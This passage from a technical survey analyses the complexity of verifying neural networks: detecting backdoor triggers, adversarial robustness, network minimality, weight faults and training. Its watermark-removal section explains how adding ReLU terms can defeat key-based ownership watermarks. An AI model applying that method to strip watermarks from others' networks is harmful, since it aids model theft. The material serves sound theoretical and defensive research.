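The hardness proof for longer prefixes can use the same network if every block except the last ranges over 0 and 1. An example of a property with three blocks is that a filter that cleans images before the network sees them has a setting for which every trigger fails on at least one image. Deciding such properties is, in general, complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further block raises the level by one.

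### Why robustness queries are not enough

Wurm points out that a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier, which answers co-NP questions, cannot be enough to find triggers unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This holds even if the algorithm chooses each call based on earlier answers. If the calls were enough, they would also determine whether a network has no trigger, so Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would be equal, and every higher level would be equal to them too. Researchers consider such a collapse unlikely for much the same reasons that they consider P = NP unlikely.

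One such algorithm proposes a patch, uses the verifier to find an input that escapes it, and then proposes only patches that none of the inputs found so far escape. In the three-clause example, if the first proposal is (0, 0), the input c = 1 escapes it, along with (0, 1) and (1, 1). Only (1, 0) is left, and c = 0 escapes it, so two inputs rule out all four patches. Unless the hierarchy collapses, the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case.

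Small patches are an exception, because we can try every filling. A patch of 3 × 3 black or white pixels has 512 fillings, but with 256 grey levels per pixel it has about 4.7 × 10²¹. The hard instances in the theorem have patches that grow with the network.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not determine how hard it is to find a trigger that somebody has actually planted. For Boolean formulas, at least, the gap between the levels also appears in practice, where ∃∀ formulas are much harder for solvers than plain satisfiability problems (Marro and Lombardi, 2023, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*). According to Wurm, trigger detectors such as Neural Cleanse combine an inner test that resembles verification with a heuristic search over patches.

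### A trigger value of ½

Wurm's proof works only if the patch values come from the finite list. With real values, the translation fails for the single clause (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u) and a patch that covers u. The clause is true for both truth values of u, so M = 1 for the patches 0 and 1. This is above the threshold of ½, so neither patch is a trigger. But at u = ½, both literals have the value 0, so M = 0 and the patch forces class 2. The network therefore has a trigger, although the Boolean formula has no matching assignment.

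The three-clause formula fails in the same way. With the patch (1, ½), the maximum of M over c is 2, reached at c = 0 and c = 1. M also stays below 2.5 for every c when a = 1 and b is strictly between ¼ and ¾.

Wurm offers this as a possible explanation for the known problem that detectors that search for triggers by gradient descent often reconstruct "triggers" nobody planted. Such a detector treats pixel values as continuous, so it can settle on a value that counts as neither true nor false. Wurm recommends searching over the values that a real patch can take. The paper contains no experiment on this, and the recommendation helps less than it seems to. An ordinary image has 256 levels per channel, and 128/255 lies well inside the interval from ¼ to ¾, so a search restricted to real pixel values could return the same patch. That result would be correct, since the patch does force class 2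 on every input. The patch is a false alarm only if pixels can only be 0 or 1.

The hardness proof still works with 256 levels if we make the network steeper. The expression ReLU(255z − 127) − ReLU(255z − 128) jumps from 0 to 1 between the neighbouring levels 127/255 and 128/255, and no allowed value falls between them. If z can be any real number, it can fall between them, where the expression is neither 0 nor 1. In a logical sentence we could rule this out by adding the condition u = 0 ∨ u = 1, but the format of the trigger problem doesn't allow it. Cucker and Koiran (1994), in *Computing over the reals with addition and order*, proved that quantifying over the reals and quantifying over {0, 1} are equivalent in a linear model of computation. Their result concerns whole complexity classes, so it does not settle a problem with a fixed format.

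The membership lemma puts the real-valued trigger problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and Wurm left open whether it is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard. A short argument that is not in Wurm's paper shows that it is. For each patch input z, let

d(z) = 1 − (value of the literal) − (value of its negation)

This measures how undecided the input is. It is 1 at z = ½ and falls to 0 at z = 0 and z = 1. Now add 3m times the sum of these numbers to the score of class 1:

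S = M + 3m · Σ d(z)

Patches of zeros and ones have no undecided inputs, so S = M for them. Rounding any other patch to zeros and ones raises M by at most 3m · Σ d(z), because an undecided input lowers the value of a true literal by d(z) and the formula contains only 3m literals. The added term makes up for this loss, so if every patch of zeros and ones fails on some input, every real-valued patch fails too. For the patch (1, ½), the score of class 1 rises from 2 to 11, above the threshold of 2.5.

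Continuous trigger search is therefore no easier in the worst case than search over a finite list. Wurm's counterexample shows only that the original network cannot be used to prove this.

### When every input is attackable

Reversing the prefix to ∀∃ expresses a different security property, which Wurm calls universal vulnerability. A network is universally vulnerable if every allowed input has some perturbation of size at most ε that changes its class. For example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 that changes class at ½ is universally vulnerable with ε = 0.6, but not with ε = 0.4, because no perturbation that small changes the class of the input 0. Universal vulnerability is different from having a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify most inputs.

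Attacks that succeed on every sampled image suggest universal vulnerability but cannot prove it. One robust input disproves it, and a single verifier call can confirm that a given input is robust, so the difficulty is in finding such an input.

In 2023, Marro and Lombardi proved that a closely related search is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their defence, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack of radius ε on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds. If an attacker moves an input x to a point x′ of another class within that radius, the defence flags x′, because x is itself a successful attack on x′. An attacker with a larger radius has to find a point that is misclassified and robust to attacks of radius ε, which is an ∃∀ problem. The attacker's problem is then harder than the defender's, although Marro and Lombardi expect the attack to be easy in practice if its radius is much larger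 than ε.

Their proof also has to deal with the value ½, so they design the network to make an attacker lose whenever any coordinate of the attacker's point is too close to ½. The construction uses step functions, so it requires inputs of fixed precision. It also requires the robust point to be in a different class from a given input, whereas universal vulnerability fails if any allowed input is robust.

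Wurm places universal vulnerability in Π₂ᵖ and leaves its hardness open. The score S settles this too, at least for perturbations measured in the max norm:

1. Let ε = ½ and fix every v input at ½, so that a perturbation can turn v into any assignment.
2. Leave the u inputs free. An input can use −1 for false and 2 for true, and perturbations of ½ then have no effect on u, because the literals' values do not change below 0 or above 1.
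3. Add an input w, fixed at 0, and let the score of class 1 be ReLU(min(S, m) − m(1 − 2w)). This is 0 at w = 0, so every unperturbed input is in class 2. At w = ½, which a perturbation can reach, it is min(S, m).

A robust input exists exactly when some assignment to u leaves the clauses unsatisfiable. The network is therefore universally vulnerable exactly when, for every assignment to u, some assignment to v satisfies the clauses. Deciding whether this holds is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

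### Comparing the outputs of two populations

Exact non-interference is too strict for trained networks, so Wurm proposes a version with a tolerance δ, called output indistinguishability. It compares two populations of inputs, such as loan applications with and without a protected attribute. For every input from either population, there must be an input from the other whose output is within δ. If one group's scores fill the range from 0 to 0.8 and the other's from 0 to 1, the smallest δ for which the property holds is 0.2.

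Wurm argues that when the property holds, nobody who sees only the output can separate the populations by more than δ, whatever their computing power. This is true of the sets of possible outputs but not of how often each output occurs. For example, both populations' scores could fill the range from 0 to 1 while nearly everyone in one scores below 0.1 and nearly everyone in the other scores above 0.9. An observer could then guess a person's population correctly almost every time, even though the property holds with δ = 0.

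The prefix ∀∃ puts this problem in Π₂ᵖ, and Wurm conjectured that it is complete. We can prove the conjecture by using S again. Let the network output the values of u, each between −1 and 2, together with the number min(S + m·f, r), where r is an input between 0 and m. The first population has f = 1, so every number from 0 to m occurs with every u. The second has f = 0, so for each u the number can be no larger than the largest S that any v gives.

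If every assignment to u has a matching v, the two populations produce the same set of outputs. Otherwise, some assignment to u has no matching v, and the first population produces an output made up of that assignment, written with −1 and 2, and the number m. Outputs of the second population with nearly the same u have a number of at most m − 1, so none is within ½ of this output. Deciding whether the populations are indistinguishable for δ = ½ therefore also decides the Π₂ᵖ-complete question about the clauses.

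### The shortest explanation of a decision

Work on explaining single decisions had reached the second level several years earlier. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the input's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. In one of their examples, an automated journal editor rejects any paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, so those two features together are a sufficient reason for rejection.

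The question "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" has the prefix ∃∀. Its difficulty depends on the kind of model:

| Model | Is this set of features sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (one linear threshold unit) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

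For a decision tree, the ∀ part is easy to check, so only the search for the set remains. For a perceptron, the search is also easy, because we can rank the features by their weights and take the most important ones. Neither the check nor the search is easy for a ReLU network.

The proof uses formulas made of terms joined by "or", where each term joins literals with "and". It reduces from the problem of deciding whether some k literals from such a formula's last term are enough to make the formula true. A network that only computes the formula is not enough for the reduction, because a short explanation might use variables outside the last term. Barceló and colleagues therefore make k + 1 copies of each outside variable and require the formula to hold for every set of copies. An explanation with k features includes nothing from at least one set, so the outside variables cannot help. The value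 ½ is not a problem here, because the features are Boolean and each is either in the explanation or not.

Asking for a minimal sufficient reason is slightly weaker than asking for the shortest one, and it avoids the second level. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux, in *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection*, call a sufficient reason minimal if no proper part of it is sufficient. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or both a stable job and a house. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor alone is the shortest sufficient reason. The job and the house together are also a minimal one, because neither is enough without the other.

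To find a minimal reason, we start with all n features and go through them once, dropping each one if the remaining features still guarantee the network's output. This takes n verifier calls. If we try dropping the guarantor first, we are left with the job and the house, which is a minimal reason but not the shortest one. No method can guarantee finding the shortest reason with a polynomial number of verifier calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

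## Why is it hard to check a network against every alternative network?

A specification can quantify over networks as well as inputs. When the networks are adversaries that perturb an input, the problem is no harder than checking ordinary robustness. Quantifying over possible replacements for the network under test adds a quantifier alternation to the formula, and researchers have only partly determined how this affects the problem's complexity.

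### Adversaries that choose a perturbation

Let D be the set of allowed perturbations, for example all vectors with max norm at most ε. Consider a family of adversary networks whose outputs always lie in D, and suppose that for every δ in D the family includes the constant network that outputs δ on every input. The following two statements are then equivalent:

- For every adversary A in the family and every input x, N behaves acceptably on x + A(x).
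- For every perturbation δ in D and every input x, N behaves acceptably on x + δ.

If the second statement is true, so is the first, because A(x) is always one of the perturbations in D. If the second is false for some δ and x, the adversary that always outputs δ makes the first false for the same x. Adversaries with rational weights cannot output an irrational δ, but this doesn't matter when linear inequalities describe D and the acceptable behaviour, because the pairs (x, δ) on which N fails then satisfy linear constraints, which have a rational solution if they have any.

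The second statement has a single block of universal quantifiers, so checking it for ReLU networks is in co-NP. Because a constant network needs no hidden units, a network that withstands every adversary without hidden units also withstands adversaries with any number of them, trained or not, as long as their outputs stay in D.

The equivalence needs both assumptions. Adversaries without biases always output 0 on the input 0, so a network can withstand all of them and still be vulnerable at that input. The equivalence also fails if we ask for one adversary that defeats N on every input. The classifier from the previous section that changes class at ½ can be defeated on every input by a perturbation of at most 0.6, but no single ReLU adversary defeats it on all of them. The perturbed input x + A(x) changes continuously with x. To defeat the classifier everywhere, it would have to be at least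 ½ for every x below ½ and at most ½ for every x above ½. It would then be exactly ½ at x = ½, so the adversary would leave that input unchanged.

### Opponents in a game

A similar argument applies to a network that plays a deterministic game with full information, such as chess, if the network always makes the same move in the same situation. An opponent's policy gives a move for every situation, so there are enormously many policies. But once the network is fixed, the opponent's moves determine the whole game. Every policy produces one sequence of moves, and every legal sequence comes from some policy, if policies can depend on the turn number. The network therefore beats every policy exactly when it beats every legal sequence of moves.

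Suppose a network and an opponent take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The opponent starts, and the network always takes one counter. The opponent has two options at each pile size from two to five, so it has 16 possible policies, but these lead to only four different games. The opponent wins by taking 1, 1 and 1, or by taking 2 and 2, and loses the other two games.

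If a game has at most polynomially many moves and each move can be computed in polynomial time, deciding whether the network always wins is in co-NP. Only the opponent's moves need quantifiers, because the network's replies, like the values of its hidden units, are determined by what came before. But deciding who wins when both sides play their best requires quantifiers that alternate with every move. If the game involves dice, checking every fixed sequence of opponent moves is no longer enough, because an opponent's policy can react to the rolls.

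### Is there a smaller network?

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls a network minimal if no network with fewer units computes the same function. Written as a formula, this is

∀N′ with fewer units ∃x N′(x) ≠ N(x)

For the max network, we can prove by hand that two hidden units are too few if all hidden units are ReLUs. The first section ruled out two units in the same layer. If the two units are in successive layers, the output depends only on a single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, so it is constant along some line. The maximum is not constant along any line, so this network cannot compute it.

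If hidden units may also compute the identity, the max network is no longer minimal, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ needs only two hidden units. We cannot find this smaller network by deleting units, since removing one or more of the max network's three units changes the function. The smaller network instead replaces the pair ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) with a single unit that computes x₂. Wurm uses this pair as an example of a network that is not minimal although every unit is necessary. Deleting units one at a time can also miss a smaller network that deleting several at once would find. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), removing either unit changes the output, but removing both does not.

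Wurm's two papers seem to disagree about the complexity of minimality. A table in Wurm's 2026 paper gives the problem the prefix ∃N′∀x but places it in Π₂ᵖ, the class for ∀∃ questions. The prefix and the class belong to opposite questions:

- "Can we shrink N?" has the form ∃N′∀x N′(x) = N(x) and belongs to Σ₂ᵖ.
- "Is N minimal?" has the form ∀N′∃x N′(x) ≠ N(x) and belongs to Π₂ᵖ.

The 2024 paper defines the problem as deciding whether N has no smaller equivalent network. It proves that this problem is in Π₂ᵖ by showing that the complement, deciding whether a smaller equivalent network exists, is in Σ₂ᵖ. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess a smaller network and then use a co-NP oracle to check that it is equivalent to N.

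This proof needs a limit on how many digits the weights can have, which Wurm (2026) makes explicit. A guess has to be short enough to write down in polynomial time, but even a network with few units could have weights with many digits. Short solutions are guaranteed when the unknowns are inputs, but not when they are weights, because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other. It is an open question whether the upper bound holds without the limit. The limit doesn't exclude any networks whose weights are stored in a fixed number of bits.

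Limited precision does lower the complexity of a simpler problem, finding weights that fit a given list of examples. Wurm notes that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete for ReLU networks with real weights, but *Why ReLU?* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete when the weights have finite precision.

### What is proved about replacements

Wurm's 2024 paper left open whether minimality is Π₂ᵖ-complete. A weaker lower bound follows from the network g in the second section, which outputs 0 everywhere if a formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise takes both values 0 and 1. A network without hidden units computes a linear expression plus a constant, which stays between 0 and 1 on all real inputs only if it is constant. Such a network can therefore replace g if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. So it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a network has a replacement of a given size, even if that size is zero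 hidden units.

Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves a similar result for approximate replacements with two hidden layers and arbitrary real weights. The error is the p-norm of the difference between the target function and its replacement over the whole input space. Finding the smallest number of hidden units is NP-hard for any fixed number of inputs d, even d = 1. Lee builds a target that is almost zero if a formula is unsatisfiable, so no hidden units are needed. If the formula is satisfiable, the target has a narrow plateau of height 1, and every sufficiently close approximation needs at least d + 2 hidden units.

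Lee uses the theorem to justify heuristics for choosing a network's size. But these instances are hard because it is hard to tell whether the target is almost zero, which is a question about one fixed network. The tolerance is also tiny, at 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for a formula with 20 variables and a network with one input.

We can also limit a replacement's depth instead of its size. Applying a ReLU to the output of the max network gives a network with two hidden layers that computes max(0, x₁, x₂). No network with one hidden layer computes this function, however many units it has, because each unit bends its output along a complete line, while max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has an equivalent with one is hard in general. Their lower bound on the running time is the same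 as the one for verification in the second section.

A related problem is known to be complete for the second level. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies replacement networks whose weights and biases must come from a given list, with each entry used at most once. The builder can still choose how to connect the units and where to put each number. Because the list is part of the problem's input, no weight can be longer than the input. The table shows how the complexity depends on what the new network has to match. The number of units includes the output unit.

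| Requirement | Units allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Match two labelled examples | 1 | NP-complete |
| Equal a ReLU network on all real inputs | 3 | DP-complete |
| Stay within 1 of a ReLU network on the unit cube | 1 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Equal a Boolean circuit on all inputs of zeros and ones | 4 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

DP contains problems that combine one NP condition with one co-NP condition, so it is below the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Exact equality is in DP for any fixed number of units because a short list of test inputs distinguishes any two candidates that compute different functions. All candidates that match the target on the list therefore compute the same function as each other. The NP condition is that some candidate matches the target on the list, and the co-NP condition is that no such candidate differs from the target elsewhere.

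Allowing an error of 1 makes the problem harder in this setting. Two candidates can both be within 1 of the target on every test input while one of them is further away elsewhere, so passing the tests no longer guarantees that a candidate is within 1 on every input. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the candidate has no hidden units and all numbers on the list are the same positive number. The main choice left is which inputs to connect, which in Myrisiotis's proof corresponds to choosing sets that together must cover every element of an exponentially large collection.

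If the number of allowed units grows with the problem, the complexity of checking exact equality on all real inputs lies somewhere between DP and Σ₂ᵖ. Myrisiotis leaves the exact class open. The result for Boolean circuits does not settle it, because two networks can agree on all inputs made of zeros and ones but differ on inputs with values between zero and one.

Researchers have proved that finding the smallest Boolean formula equivalent to a given one is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is difficult to extend such a proof to networks because the new proof must rule out every small network that computes the function, including those that don't resemble a formula. Even a single unit can be written with many different weights; for example, ReLU(x) = ½·ReLU(2x).

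### Removing a watermark

The owner of a network can watermark it by training it to give prescribed outputs on a few secret key inputs, which are unlike ordinary data. If a suspected copy gives the same outputs on the keys, that is evidence of theft. A thief would like a network that works equally well on ordinary data but does not give the prescribed outputs on the keys.

Wurm turns this into a decision problem. Linear inequalities describe the operating region, and the keys lie outside it. The question is whether some network N′ with at most s units equals N on the whole region and gives a different output on at least one key. This question has the form ∃N′∀x and is in Σ₂ᵖ if the weights have limited length. Wurm conjectures that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and suggests adapting a proof about the shortest equivalent Boolean formula, but has not done so.

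Suppose the max network has to work where both inputs are between 0 and 4, and its key is (−3, −1), with output −1. The unit h₃ = ReLU(−x₂) outputs 0 throughout that range. If a thief deletes it, the network still computes the maximum there, but its output on the key becomes 0.

A thief who is allowed to add a few units can always succeed under this definition. A key outside the region violates at least one of the inequalities that define the region, say a·x ≤ b. Adding ReLU(a·x − b) to the output changes it on the key but nowhere inside the region. This takes one extra unit per hidden layer. The thief does not need to know the keys, because adding such a term for every inequality changes the output everywhere outside the region.

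The formal problem can therefore be hard only if the size limit s leaves little or no room for extra units. This makes it a poor model of most real thefts, where a slightly larger network would work just as well. The definition also omits a protection that real watermarks have. Nobody can describe the set of ordinary photographs with a short list of inequalities, so a thief cannot easily write down a term that is zero on all of them and positive on the keys.

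### One candidate at a time

An equivalence checker takes two networks and either confirms that they agree or returns an input on which they differ. If a thief proposes a network N′, the checker can show that N′ differs from N somewhere in the operating region and that this attempt has failed, but not that the next one will fail. As Wurm points out, an equivalence checker alone can therefore never certify that a watermark is irremovable. It also cannot certify on its own that a network is minimal, because a proof has to exclude every smaller network, although a single smaller equivalent network is enough to disprove the claim.

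Trying every alternative network is rarely possible. A network with two inputs, one layer of two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases. If each takes eight bits, there are 2⁷² such networks.

As in the search for triggers, we can do better by keeping the inputs the checker returns and proposing only candidates that fit all of them. Finding such a candidate is again the NP-complete fitting problem, and the search may take a very large number of rounds. Wurm conjectures that watermark removal is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If so, no method can always decide it with polynomially many calls to an equivalence checker and a fitting program unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

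Myrisiotis's result for a fixed number of units shows that a single equivalence check is enough when we have the list of test inputs. All candidates that fit the list compute the same function, so checking one of them gives the answer for all. Without such a list, we need a mathematical argument about the whole class of alternatives, like the one about bends for the max network.

### Attacking a network and choosing robust parameters

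Alternative networks can also be versions of one network with different parameters. Marro and Lombardi compared the problem of an attacker, who faces a finished network, with that of a defender, who still has to choose the parameters θ:

- Attack: is there an input x′ within distance ε of x that the network puts in a different class from x?
- Defence: is there an allowed choice of θ such that the network puts every x′ within distance ε of x in the same class as x?

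The attack problem is NP-complete and the defence problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Inputs have fixed precision, as in ordinary image formats, and a quick test determines which values of θ are allowed. The paper's printed definition of the defence problem joins this test to the robustness condition with "implies", so any forbidden θ would satisfy it trivially. The proof uses "and", which is clearly the intended reading.

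The hardness proof starts from the same problem about two groups of variables as the proof for backdoor triggers. The first group becomes the parameters, each either 0 or 1, and the second becomes the inputs. The starting point x has every input at ½, and ε is ½, so an attacker can reach any assignment to the inputs. The network always puts x in class 0. It puts any other point in class 1 exactly when the parameters and the rounded inputs make all the clauses true. A choice of parameters is therefore robust exactly when no assignment to the second group makes all the clauses true.

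The parameters here take the place of the earlier trigger values. In the previous section's three-clause example, if a and b are parameters and c is the input, no choice of a and b is robust, but adding the fourth clause makes a = b = 1 robust. Restricting the parameters to 0 and 1 keeps the problem in the polynomial hierarchy, but it may not stay there if weights can vary continuously.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why new defences keep failing. One of their examples is defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first. Its inventors published it in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year by adjusting existing attacks. Marro and Lombardi's theorems concern the worst case, but they argue that the proof's two ingredients, networks as complex as Boolean formulas and a condition on all nearby inputs, also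 occur in practice.

The explanation has a gap, however. An attack that breaks a published defence shows that a particular finished network was not robust. The defence's inventors could have discovered this by solving the attack problem themselves, and certifying that no attack exists is a co-NP problem. The Σ₂ᵖ result is about finding robust parameters, not checking parameters already found.

The defence theorem also has no accuracy requirement. Without one, setting all the weights in the last layer to zero makes an ordinary network robust, because it then chooses the same class for every input. The hard instances avoid this only because their test for allowed parameters excludes such weights. Marro's thesis *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, which contains an earlier version of the theorems, states a more realistic goal. The network must have an average loss below some threshold and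 be robust around every genuine input. If we measure the loss on a finite list of examples and describe the genuine inputs with linear inequalities, this goal still has the form ∃θ∀x∀x′, so it stays at the second level when the parameters have limited precision.

Marro and Lombardi list other advantages that attackers have, which do not depend on this theorem. An attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while a defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. These advantages could explain many broken defences even if robust parameters were easy to find.

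Their results also imply a limit on how hard a defender can make an attack. If a classifier runs in polynomial time on inputs of fixed precision, attacking it is in NP, however its designers trained it. Counter-Attack, their defence from the previous section, avoids this limit by solving an NP-hard problem for every input.

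## What if the weights themselves may change?

In the hard problems so far, the weights were either fixed or chosen from a finite list. A hardware fault or an analog chip can shift a weight to any real number within some tolerance. Checking all the altered copies of a network then involves products of unknowns, and nobody knows whether the problem is still in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Products of unknowns

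Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, y = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x). If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, then y = 6x for every positive x, which is linear. If w₁, w₂ and x are all unknown and positive, then y = w₁·w₂·x, which is outside linear arithmetic. If we know x and w₁, the expression is linear in w₂.

Now suppose both edges carry the same weight w, so the input 1 gives the output w². The only w between 1 and 2 that makes the output exactly 2 is √2, which is irrational. This cannot happen with fixed weights, because the constraints are then linear.

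### The existential theory of the reals

The following small system has the same feature:

a·b = 1,  b + b = a,  with a and b between ½ and 2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 2b² = 1, so the only solution is a = √2 ≈ 1.414 and b = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Such systems are the basis of the class ∃ℝ from the first section. Miltzow (2026) describes ∃ℝ in *Beyond Bits* as a version of NP in which the proposed answer may contain real numbers and the checker can add, multiply and compare them exactly.

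Even whole-number solutions can be too long for an ordinary checker. Schaefer and colleagues give an example in which x₀ = 2 and each later variable must be the square of the one before. After 40 squarings, the number has more than 300 billion digits.

Sums a + b = c and inversions a·b = 1, with all variables between ½ and 2, are enough to make the problem ∃ℝ-complete. Inversions give squares, because

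x² = x + 1 / ( 1/(x − 1) − 1/x )

and squares give products, because 4yz = (y + z)² − (y − z)².

### From equations to a harmful fault

Wurm asks whether a network's output can fall in a forbidden region for some allowed input and some choice of weights within their tolerances. An adversary chooses these weights, whereas the noise in the second section is random. The proof turns any system of sums and inversions into a network whose only input is fixed at 1 and whose units are identity units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. The interval of values that an uncertain weight may take is called its box.

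1. Each variable becomes a weight on an edge from the input, and its box is the variable's range. In the example, two units therefore output a and b.
2. For the inversion a·b = 1, we add a weight q with the same box as b and put it on two edges. One leads from the input to a new unit, which outputs q. The other leads from the unit for a to another new unit, which outputs q·a. The forbidden region requires q = b and q·a = 1.
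3. For the sum b + b = a, we add this equation to the description of the forbidden region. It needs no new weight.

The only harmful fault in this network is a = √2 and b = q = 1/√2. In general, a harmful fault exists exactly when the system has a solution, so deciding whether one exists is ∃ℝ-hard. The problem is also in ∃ℝ, because we can write one polynomial equation for each unit. All the values in the construction are positive, so replacing the identity units with ReLUs does not change the result.

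With fixed weights, a network of identity units computes only a linear expression plus a constant, so a linear program can verify it in polynomial time. Uncertain weights probably take the problem out of the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm writes that they do, but this has not been proved, and Schaefer and colleagues describe the relationship between ∃ℝ and the hierarchy as wide open.

Tighter tolerances do not help in the worst case. Wurm starts from a problem in *Framework for ∃ℝ-Completeness of Two-Dimensional Packing Problems* (2020) that stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the ranges shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of variables. In the example, we could restrict a to 1.41–1.42 and the other two weights to 0.70–0.71 without changing the answer. Products still matter at this scale. If two weights are 1 + s and 1 + t, their product is 1 + s + t + st. With a tolerance of 0.001,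 st is at most a millionth, but exact equations can isolate it by subtracting the other terms.

### The safety question

An engineer who certifies a network needs the opposite answer, that every copy with weights in the boxes behaves acceptably on every allowed input. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that this problem is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of ∃ℝ problems. The proof adds up the errors in all the equations, using |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). In the example, the network outputs

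h = |q − b| + |q·a − 1| + |2b − a|

and the safety requirement is h > 0.

Suppose a tester tries a = 1.414 and b = q = 0.707. Then h is about 0.0003, so this copy passes. Every copy that digital memory can hold also passes, because its weights are rational and h is zero only at the irrational solution. The exact answer is still "unsafe". If the requirement were h ≥ 0.001, the tester's copy would fail, so the example depends on a requirement with no margin. Adding a margin may not remove the worst case in general, since Schaefer and colleagues mention an ∃ℝ-complete problem about arrangements of lines whose solutions always stay valid after small changes.

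The safety question is ∀ℝ-complete for identity units too, provided that several edges can share a weight. Wurm leaves this case open, arguing that identity units cannot combine all the errors into one non-negative number. That is true if the unknowns are inputs, but here they are weights, and a network can multiply weights. Suppose a unit outputs u = 2b − a, and its outgoing edges carry the weights b and a again. The next layers can then compute 2b·u − a·u = u². We can square the error a·b − 1 in the same way. The sum of all the squares is zero exactly when the weights solve the system.

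### Mixed-integer programs and shared weights

Many complete verifiers translate a ReLU network with fixed weights into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. If we make the uncertain weights variables too, the constraints contain products of variables and are no longer linear.

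Wurm points out that no other polynomial-size translation can work either, unless ∃ℝ = NP. If a mixed-integer linear program has a solution, it has a short one, so deciding whether a solution exists is in NP. A polynomial-time translation of every fault question into such a program would therefore put the fault problem in NP. Because the fault problem is ∃ℝ-hard, every other problem in ∃ℝ would then be in NP too.

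This argument relies on the weight q lying on two edges. Convolutional layers also share weights, because they apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is if each weight lies on a single edge and has its own box. The main idea for an answer appears earlier, in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020). Their method merges units of a large network into a smaller network whose weights are intervals, then bounds the smaller network's outputs with a mixed-integer linear program.

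Suppose an edge carries a value v ≥ 0 and its weight may be anything from l to r. The weighted value z can then be anything from l·v to r·v, so we can drop the weight and treat z as an unknown with the linear constraints l·v ≤ z ≤ r·v. If v is negative, the bounds swap. No other edge uses the weight, so this loses no information. Once we guess the activation pattern and the sign of every value, only a linear program remains.

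When no edges share weights, finding a harmful fault is therefore in NP, and for ReLU networks it is NP-complete, as it is with fixed weights. It is NP-complete even for identity units, because if an input and a weight both lie between −1 and 1 and their product must be 1, the input must be 1 or −1, and these two values can represent true and false.

The same method settles the single-fault case, which Wurm also lists as open. If the only uncertain weight lies on a single edge, two linear programs are enough for a network of identity units, one for each sign of the value that the weight multiplies. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete. It stays in NP if several edges share the uncertain weight. To show this, we also guess which constraints hold with equality at a corner of the solution set. The inputs and unit values then become ratios of polynomials in that one weight, and a polynomial-time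 algorithm can decide whether the resulting inequalities are solvable.

These cases limit what the ∃ℝ theorem implies for hardware. Wurm describes analog chips, where every weight is slightly uncertain, as exactly the theorem's setting. But if such a chip runs a fully connected network with a separate device for each weight, a mixed-integer solver can in principle give an exact answer. The simplification fails if the network reuses weights. It also fails if the property compares two inputs, as monotonicity does, because both runs then use the same altered weights.

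For shared weights, we can still compute bounds that are sound but not exact. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) gives two methods for finding intervals that contain every output when inputs, weights and biases all vary. These intervals can be too wide. For example, if two edges share a weight w between 1 and 2 and the output is w − w, the output is always 0, but a method that treats the edges as independent gives the interval from −1 to 1.

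### Training a network to fit data

Training applies the same weights to every data point, even if no two edges in the network share a weight. The exact training problem is to decide whether some choice of weights keeps the total error on a finite list of examples at or below a threshold. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete (*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, 2021), even when the network has identity units, one hidden layer and three outputs, the data consist of zeros and ones, and the threshold is zero.

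Their data points encode the equations. Suppose an edge with weight a leads from an input to a hidden unit, and an edge with weight b leads from that unit to an output. An example with input 1 and desired output 1 then forces a·b = 1. Other examples force each variable x of the original system to appear as four weights, x, −x, 1/x and −1/x. A sum constraint needs one more example, with three inputs set to 1, which forces three of these weights to add up to zero.

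Wurm argues that training is this hard because weights multiply the values of units, not because of the optimisation or the activation function. The case of weights on single edges shows that products alone are not enough; the same weight must also appear in several constraints.

Abrahamsen's hard networks leave out chosen edges. If every edge between neighbouring layers is present, training a network of identity units reduces to linear regression, which has efficient algorithms. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that ReLU networks are hard to train even with every edge present. Two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs are enough to make the problem hard. Some training sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. With one output, the problem is in NP.

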